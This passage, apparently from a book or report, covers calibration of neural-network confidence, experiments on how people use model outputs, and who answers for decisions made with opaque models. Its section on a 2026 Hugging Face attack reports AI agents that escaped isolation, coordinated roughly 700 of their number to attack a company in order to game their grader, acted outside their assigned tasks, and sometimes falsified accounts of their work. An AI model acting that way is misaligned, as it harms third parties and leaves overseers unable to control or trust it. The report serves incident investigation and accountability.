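Even an exact posterior might not make a neural network's stated confidence believable. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, calculated the posterior exactly by restricting a two-layer network's inner weights to a fixed list of possibilities, 200,000 of them in the first experiment. Entries that fitted the training data equally well could still make clearly different predictions for a new case. In a second experiment, they built a list whose entries all fitted the data almost as well as possible, and the uncertainty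 did not shrink as the network and the dataset grew together. They conclude that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated, though a list is only a rough substitute for the continuous priors that people normally use.

A prior over weights is also much harder to inspect than the officers' prior of 0.10. Anyone can argue about whether one contact in ten is a drone, but nobody has an opinion about whether a particular weight is likely to be between −1 and 1, since its effect depends on all the others. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes many weights but none of the network's answers. Sheinkman and Wade call it a major challenge to understand what beliefs about weights imply about the network's behaviour.

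A statistician can find out what a prior assumes by simulation, as in a prior predictive check. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for an image network from an ordinary-looking normal prior and ran photographs through the resulting networks. A typical network put nearly all the photographs in the same few categories, whatever they showed. No one would have chosen that belief about photographs or could have seen it in the formula for the prior. So although a Bayesian neural network has a written prior, as a traceable model should, an operator can't tell from it what the network assumes about drones.

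### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, leaves the network alone and replaces its single answer with a set of answers. Suppose the crew has 99 photographs, none of them used in training, and knows what each one shows. To get sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, an engineer would do the following:

1. Run each photograph through the network and give it an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label.
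2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.60.
3. For a new contact, keep every label whose error score would be 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

If the network gives "drone" 0.98, the set contains only "drone". If it gives "drone" 0.55 and "bird" 0.45, the set contains both, and the officer knows that the picture could show either.

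The guarantee has a short proof. If the new contact comes from the same source as the 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are not calibrated, though a poor network produces more sets that contain both labels.

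The assumption is that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It fails if the season changes or an enemy starts choosing what the ship sees. The 90% is also an average over different batches of 99 photographs, and the real figure for one batch typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points.

More seriously, the guarantee is an average over all contacts. If 100 of 1,000 contacts are drones and the rest are birds, sets that always contain only "bird" are right 90% of the time and miss every drone. An engineer can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold from drones alone, so that the guarantee also covers them. That takes at least nine identified drones, and preferably many more.

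### When the data change

Most of these guarantees weaken when conditions change, which is often when an operator most needs to know how far to trust a model. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on images that were progressively blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted. Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased, though ensembles performed best overall. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but poorly on badly corrupted ones, because the researchers had chosen the temperature using clean images.

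Sheinkman and Wade tried a harsher version, training their networks on the middle of a curve and testing them on the two ends. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on wide networks was among the more accurate methods, but its intervals were so narrow at the ends, where it had no data, that their coverage was almost zero. Sheinkman and Wade didn't expect any method to do well in such an extreme test, and the sampling may have missed plausible versions of the network. The curve also had only one input, which makes it far simpler than a photograph.

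Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that Bayesian neural networks could lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when pictures were noisy, and they identified one reason. In some collections of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the output during training, so the data give no information about them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a new picture has noise in the corners, the network multiplies it by essentially random weights. Ordinary training usually shrinks the unused weights toward zero, so the noise does less harm. The Bayesian calculation is correct here, but the prior suits noisy pictures poorly.

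Artificial noise is only a rough guide to the changes that occur in practice. Drug companies use models to predict how a compound will behave in a laboratory test, and the confidence of those predictions helps chemists decide which compounds to make. The chemists' projects change, so a model trained on past compounds has to make predictions about new kinds. In 2025 Hannah Rosa Friesacher and colleagues used real pharmaceutical data collected over time to compare ensembles, Bayesian methods and others on later data. The compounds and the test results had both shifted considerably, by amounts that depended on the test, and large shifts damaged the uncertainty estimates of popular methods. The study gives developers a good reason to test confidence on their most recent data, because a random sample of old and new cases would hide the change.

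### Explicit models fitted by opaque networks

Some scientists combine a model they can read with a network they can't. Suppose an epidemiologist writes a program that simulates an outbreak person by person, with a parameter for how easily the disease spreads. The assumptions are explicit, but the likelihood is out of reach. Countless chains of infection could have produced the same daily case counts, and calculating the likelihood would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. *Neural simulation-based inference* avoids the sum:

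1. Draw a value of the parameter from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to produce artificial case counts.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Train a network to take case counts as input and give a probability distribution for the parameter as output, rewarding it for putting high probability on the value that was really used.
5. Give the trained network the real case counts.

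With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the distribution that earns the highest average reward is the true posterior. The approach resembles TabPFN's, except that here an expert wrote the simulator to describe one process.

The network's approximation can still be poor. In 2022 Joeri Hermans and colleagues tested the main methods of this kind and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Ensembles were more reliable. Scientists can look for this fault with the rank test described earlier for Bayesian software, which takes little computing time here because a trained network produces each posterior almost instantly. They can also count how often the network's 95% intervals contain the known true value in fresh simulations. Passing these tests shows that the network is right on average across the simulated cases, but it could still be wrong about the one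 real outbreak.

The tests also can't reveal a faulty simulator, just as a Bayesian model can pass tests on its own simulated data even if the model is wrong. When the simulator is wrong, the network's approximation may also fail, because the real data differ from everything the network was trained on. One safeguard is a posterior predictive check on the network's posterior.

Nachman and Thaler build a related safeguard into the confidence interval. They used a network to estimate the strong coupling constant, which measures the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, from simulated particle collisions. Their method produces confidence intervals from an approximate likelihood, without a prior. When the "real" data came from the same simulator settings that the analysis assumed, the estimate was close to the true value of 0.160. When they changed two other settings in the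 data but not in the analysis, the estimate fell to about 0.156, and the standard interval shrank around that wrong value as they added data.

They then trained a second model to distinguish the data from the best-fitting simulation. The more easily it could tell them apart, the more they widened the interval. With 25,000 particle jets, the result was about as precise as 480 jets would normally allow, and the interval still contained 0.160. The second model didn't identify which of the simulation's settings were wrong. But those settings have names and physical meanings, so a physicist can question them one by one, which nobody can do with the network's weights.

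An opaque network is more acceptable here than in most settings. The scientist can generate as many test cases as she likes and knows the right answer to each, so she can test the network's performance thoroughly. The assumptions about the world remain in the simulator and the prior, where other scientists can dispute them.

### Accurate confidence and examinable confidence

Stated confidence can be accurate even if nobody can examine the grounds for it. After temperature scaling, the confidence of the network that Guo and colleagues tested was off by about one percentage point on average, but no one could say why it assigned 90% to one photograph and 70% to another. By contrast, anyone can read the distance model's assumption about measurement error, but its 95% intervals miss the true value a third of the time.

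A Bayesian model's stated confidence, like a neural network's, can be checked only against outcomes. If a bank accepts a posterior probability of default because it came from Bayes' theorem, without checking how many such borrowers defaulted, it has no better evidence of calibration than a bank that accepts a network's softmax score without that check.

Being able to examine the grounds for a stated confidence helps most before the outcomes are known. In fog, the ship's officers can keep the ratio for the radar return and stop relying on the camera. If they had only the network, they would know to trust its 0.98 less in fog, but not how much less until enough contacts had been identified. The officers can adjust only as well as they know how fog affects each instrument, so a stated assumption helps them little if nobody has evidence about it.

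## Do operators judge better when they can see inside the model?

The ship's officers can correct an assumption only if they notice that it doesn't fit the contact they are assessing. Much of the case for inspectable models depends on the idea that people who can read a model will catch more of its mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same model, showing only one group how it works, and comparing the groups' decisions.

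### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, and all of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Four groups also had help from a linear regression. The model used either all eight facts or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and people saw either its coefficients and prediction or only its prediction. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment,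 so differences in their behaviour came from the display.

The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It worked well for ordinary apartments but did not use the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, it predicted a price, before rounding, $638,000 higher than for a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment that was 62 square feet larger (2 × $350,000 − 62 × $1,000). Anyone who saw the coefficients had the information needed to spot this.

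In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then went through twelve new ones, of which the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the person's guess at it and $u_a$ the person's own estimate, the two main measures were

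$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad\qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

A low simulation error meant the person understood how the model behaved. A low deviation was better for ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the people using it, but a high deviation was better for an overpriced apartment.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-fact model were much better at predicting its output than the other three groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistics. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Both groups would have done better by copying their model's prediction. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

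For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed slightly closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's prediction. However, people who could see the coefficients estimated that apartment's selling price less accurately than those who could not, and people with no model were the most accurate.

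The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The pattern was the same, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was slightly larger.

### Why seeing the coefficients made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. A screen full of coefficients might distract people from the apartment itself. People might also anchor on a number they had just entered, keeping their own estimate close to it. Those who understood the two-fact model had correctly guessed its very high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. Those with a hidden model had often entered a lower number because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

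The third experiment removed that anchor. A thousand people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first and final estimates. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People who saw the simple model's coefficients did not give the advice a significantly different weight from people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. This time, however, people with visible models corrected the prices of the overpriced apartments about as well as everyone else. They had already studied each apartment on their own, so they may have had a chance to notice the extra bathrooms.

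In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-fact model and did not have to guess its predictions. For the unusual apartments, half of them saw a red message about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations. People who saw the message corrected the model more overall, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

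This supports the explanation that the coefficients distracted people, since the gap remained without the anchor until something drew attention to the apartment. The message also told people what to do, so part of the improvement may come from following an instruction. Someone also had to know which apartments were unusual. A Bayesian model can give some warnings like this, as it could for the missile it classified as a drone, but it could not warn about bedrooms if, like the apartment model, it had no information about them.

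Because the researchers could read the model, they saw its large coefficient for bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. Seeing the coefficients thus helped experts find a weakness in advance but made it harder for users to notice it in a particular case. A watch officer with ten seconds to decide is in the users' position, while an auditor with weeks to spend is in the experts'.

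The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and they used one model for one task. They may also have distrusted the two-fact model because they could see six facts that it ignored. A loan officer who uses the same points table every day would probably find it less distracting than someone who first saw it ten minutes ago.

### Learning what a confidence score is worth

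A display can show how sure a model is without showing how it works. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, argue that this also counts as transparency, provided the confidence is well calibrated and people understand it. They warn that a poorly chosen display can backfire. If a cancer model gives each patient a 95% interval, and the interval for many healthy patients includes early cancer, doctors may start to ignore it.

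Network confidence scores are often badly calibrated, but operators might learn to correct for that. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, a person watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and the AI's confidence in it. The person judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so only the confidence score could help. Each person saw one of four kinds of score. Someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

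| Confidence score | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI almost perfectly well, ending up as accurate as those with the standard score. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into the probability *v* that the person thinks it is right:

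$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much attention the person gives the score. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. For the overconfident AI, average trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and average attention to the score rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. These averages imply that people at first expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence exceeded roughly 25%, and that by the end this cut-off had risen to about 66%, not far from the best possible value of 75%.

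Reversed scores were much harder to use. By the end, 44% of the people who saw them were still judging no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed had learned to ignore the score but not to use it in reverse. An operator could face a similar problem if a network were most confident on the unfamiliar pictures it gets wrong.

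The results depend on immediate feedback, which few operators get. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a ship's crew may never identify a contact that flies away. The AI in the dot task was also wrong in about 25 of the 50 trials, which gave participants many mistakes to learn from. An operator whose network is right 98% of the time would see about one mistake in 50 cases.

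### Calibrated scores that people don't use differently

If operators can't learn to correct a score, engineers can calibrate it for them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibration changes how people act. In one experiment, 150 people saw a neural network's estimate of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the network's estimate of the chance that a borrower would repay. Calibration cut the average error in stated confidence from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

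People rated the calibrated network no more trustworthy than the original, and their decisions followed its probabilities no more closely. Each version had only 30 or 35 users, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The original network's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, so people had little difference to react to.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated scores for a known bias in how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a stated probability *p* feels like

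$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The researchers set γ to 0.71, which means a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 5% feels like about 11%. They therefore displayed roughly 90% when the real probability was 79%. In both experiments, participants' decisions tracked the displayed probabilities more closely than with the plain calibrated scores. Participants' trust ratings did not change.

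Closer tracking doesn't prove that decisions improved, and Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether they did. The adjustment also deliberately makes the displayed numbers wrong. Operators who received feedback, like the people in the dot experiment, might learn that "90%" means 79% and start to discount it, which would undo the benefit. A bank that had to defend a refusal would struggle to explain why its staff had seen an altered figure.

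### More detailed warnings

An answer from a language model contains many claims, and the model may be more reliable on some than on others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to judge answers to eight hard medical questions. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Everyone could check the answer by following links or searching the web.

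Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for the group without uncertainty information (an odds ratio of 1.62). Agreement appeared to rise for both wrong and right answers. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for the group without scores, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Yet the people who saw scores were less confident in their own answers, by 0.4 standard deviations.

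None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately used scores of ordinary quality, with their overconfidence left in. Each level of detail also needed its own way of calculating and drawing the scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of design. The experiment does show that a more detailed warning can replace outside checking, which is dangerous if the warning comes from the same model that made the mistake.

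Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance also had little effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess an AI that looks for skin cancer. For each of 15 pictures, they saw a score for melanoma, a score for how familiar the picture was to the model, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result. Before starting, one group saw examples in which rotating, blurring or brightening a picture changed the AI's answer even though the skin was the same. Other groups saw only confident predictions, only uncertain ones, a mixture, or no examples.

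Only the group that saw the distorted pictures differed reliably from the group with no examples in how well its ratings matched the AI's performance, and that difference depended on which measure of performance the researchers used. The choice of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust was calibrated. The particular set of pictures a person saw explained about 31%, but some of that would appear even if people noticed no difference between the sets. Someone who rates every picture at 70% will be 10 points out for a set on which the AI is right 80% of the time and 20 points out for a set on which it is right half the time.

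People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. This is what the dot experiment would suggest, although the tasks were too different to compare directly.

### What many experiments show together

A single experiment may have used an unhelpful task or an ugly display, so it helps to combine many. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision, and on average that person either lost some of the AI's accuracy or added less than they could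 have.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result, but the relative skill of people and the AI did. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

One experiment in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, the ship's officers will gain most from a model on contacts they can already identify fairly well, and may do harm by overruling it on contacts they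 can't.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, hints at how this happens. Across 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people who were least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those who were most sure switched 36% of the time. This is sensible if people can tell when they are right. The evidence comes from only 27 people, and the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data.

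In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same overall pattern with generative AI, which produces text or images. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

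That finding is more favourable to explanations, but it compares different experiments, which may also have differed in task difficulty or AI quality. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI would also raise their scores if the AI is usually right. The bail experiment showed how easily an explanation can lead people to trust a model more than they should. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the new synthesis, and its authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in individual results are likely.

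Explanations may not even make people feel more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups were equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI about equally. When the AI's stated certainty was high, people's confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

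### Whether trained operators do better

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who had no training with the system and little to lose. Experience might protect operators from being distracted by a display or misled by a high confidence score.

Experiments with medical staff suggest that seeing inside a model protects them only partly from its errors. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with severe breathing problems from written cases and chest X-rays. Working alone, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Those models lowered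 accuracy by 11.3 points without highlights and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the staff did not pick up on the bias even though the highlights fell on irrelevant parts of the image.

The apartment study had a similar result, although the clinicians saw post-hoc explanations of a network and the members of the public saw a regression's real coefficients. In both cases, people could see evidence of a serious fault and still followed the model too closely.

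Long experience helps more than a display does. Also in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and about 46% among the most experienced.

Skilled people can judge AI suggestions well when they know the subject and keep track of results. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases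 and let a wrong one replace their own correct answer in 1.7%.

When the quiz players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to choose an answer was hardly better than tossing a coin. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question did help, making players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players can check such clues against what they know. But they also gave weight to superficial features, such as quotations, that didn't indicate whether the AI was right. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

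The quiz players also learned the result of each question, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Like the players, watch officers know their subject, but they see far fewer confirmed answers. The lay experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of mistake officers may make, but not to how often they will make them.

### What to put on the operator's screen

The best-supported change to the display is a warning about unusual cases, which led people in the apartment study to correct large errors whether or not they could see the model. This suggests that the ship's display should show a prominent alert when a reading is improbable for both drones and birds, with the table of ratios available on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

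Confidence scores improved judgment when people quickly found out whether the AI was right. A crew that shows officers these scores should therefore record what each contact turned out to be and tell them how often the network was right at each level of confidence. It also seems wise to have officers state their own view before they see the model's answer. In the one apartment experiment that used this order, people who could see inside the model caught errors as well as those who could not, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first.

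Seeing the model's coefficients helped people predict what it would do, which is useful to someone who has to plan around the model or apply its rule by hand. In the first apartment experiment, it also made people slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not make them follow the model more closely. The increase in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

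None of these experiments gave one group a Bayesian model and another a deep network. A fair test would need two equally accurate models with similar confidence and similar mistakes. Otherwise, officers might rely on one more appropriately only because it was right more often. The test would also need to let officers change a prior or a ratio and recalculate. The people pricing apartments could only look at the coefficients, so their failures don't show what officers would do with a model they could adjust.

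## Who answers for a decision made with an opaque model

An operator who acts on a model's wrong answer may have had ten seconds to decide and no way to check the answer. If the error hurts someone, other people have to work out whether to blame the operator, the managers who supplied the model, the company that built it, or nobody.

### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there can be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person knew enough about it and could have controlled it. But a machine that keeps learning in use can follow rules that nobody wrote, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold either responsible. He thought society would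 have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Koch, who thinks it immoral to use technology that people can't control, would be more willing to give up some of them.

Matthias's argument is weaker when people can predict how often a model will err. A bank can't tell which applicants its network will wrongly refuse, but if tests show that one refusal in 20 is wrong, it can plan for those errors and pay someone to hear appeals. The law can also make people pay for harm without blaming them. In many countries, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if nobody expected it. The remaining responsibility gap mostly concerns who is morally to blame for a particular error that surprised everyone.

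The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

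Elish worked from a few case histories, so she can't show how often this happens. But the aftermath of a 2018 crash fits the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had not correctly predicted her path. They blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors said they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver, who deserved some of the blame, was the only person charged, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

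An organisation can put its staff in the same position by requiring them to approve every output of a network that they can't check.

### Kroll's reply

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the idea that a system can be so opaque that nobody can answer for it. Before a system goes into use, someone decides that it is good enough for the job, and others can ask why. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to train a model on whatever data it had without considering what the results should mean. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but the law still holds them to a standard of care.

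Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its inner steps. One is to examine how people designed it, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. The other is to measure what goes in, what comes out and what happens afterwards. ProPublica's journalists used the second method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest. Without the secret formula, they found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll adds that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the designers' choice to make each score mean the same risk for everyone. People can ask the designers to defend that choice.

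This is a good answer to Matthias when the question is why an organisation used a model, but it doesn't tell a loan applicant why she got her score. Kroll thinks such explanations matter less than careful testing, and he argues against relying on an individual right to them because they don't show how a system treats whole groups. He also accepts that information alone doesn't make anyone accountable, because an authority can have all the audit data it needs and still fail to act.

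### Four questions for an inquiry

Matthias and Kroll partly answer different questions, because "who is responsible?" combines several that need different evidence. Suppose the ship's network labels a contact "bird" at dusk, and the watch officer lets it approach. The contact is a drone, and it injures two sailors. Engineers had retrained the network a month earlier.

| Question | Evidence an inquiry needs | Does it need a traceable model? |
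|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The picture, the version of the network, its output, and what the officer saw and did | No, records are enough |
| Why did the model label it a bird? | A way to follow the label back to its causes | Yes, though experiments can give a partial answer |
| Was it reasonable to use the model? | Test results, known weaknesses, approvals, and the officer's training and time to decide | Mostly records, but a readable model may show that someone should have noticed the fault |
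| Who pays? | Contracts, insurance and the law on liability | Only if the law makes the injured person prove the cause |

If the test records contain no pictures taken at dusk, the inquiry can criticise whoever approved the network, even if it doesn't know why the network failed. If the engineers kept the old version, the inquiry can run both versions on the same picture. It can also brighten the picture and see whether the label changes to "drone". If the label changes, that would be good evidence that darkness mattered, but it wouldn't show how the network used it.

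The Bayesian model would make it easier to assign responsibility for the error. If the error came from a prior of 0.10 or from multiplying two ratios, investigators can ask who made that choice and on what evidence. Nobody chose the network's weights one by one, so investigators have to ask about the choices people did make, such as which photographs and tests to use and whether to retrain.

### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

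A 2026 investigation shows how much people can learn from good records of opaque models. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

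OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

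From these they worked out the main events. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July some of them found a way to communicate. About 1,200 eventually did so, and about 700 of those joined the attack, which began on 11 July. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

The agents' written reasoning helped explain why they attacked Hugging Face. Many of them had been given exercises that were impossible by mistake, and they wanted to trick the program that scored their answers. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how that program worked. They also believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check. This belief would have been hard to discover from a list of actions alone. The reasoning also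 showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified what it did on a small scale. Some communication was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators couldn't tell why so many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, so their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their account of the events.

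They did not establish why the models were disposed to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* contains no judgment on whether OpenAI had been careful enough. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. Earlier incidents during training, which might show whether OpenAI should have expected trouble, were outside its scope, as were OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say they note wherever anything important to their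 conclusions is missing. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy objected to these terms and wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

Matthias's argument fits this case in one respect, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But there was no operator who approved each step and could take the blame. Kroll asks who decided the tests were safe to run, and here that was OpenAI.

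### The European right to an explanation

Few people harmed by a decision can investigate the company that made it, so they depend on what the law entitles them to know. In the European Union, data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

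The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that phrase means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

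An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should get the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year. The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

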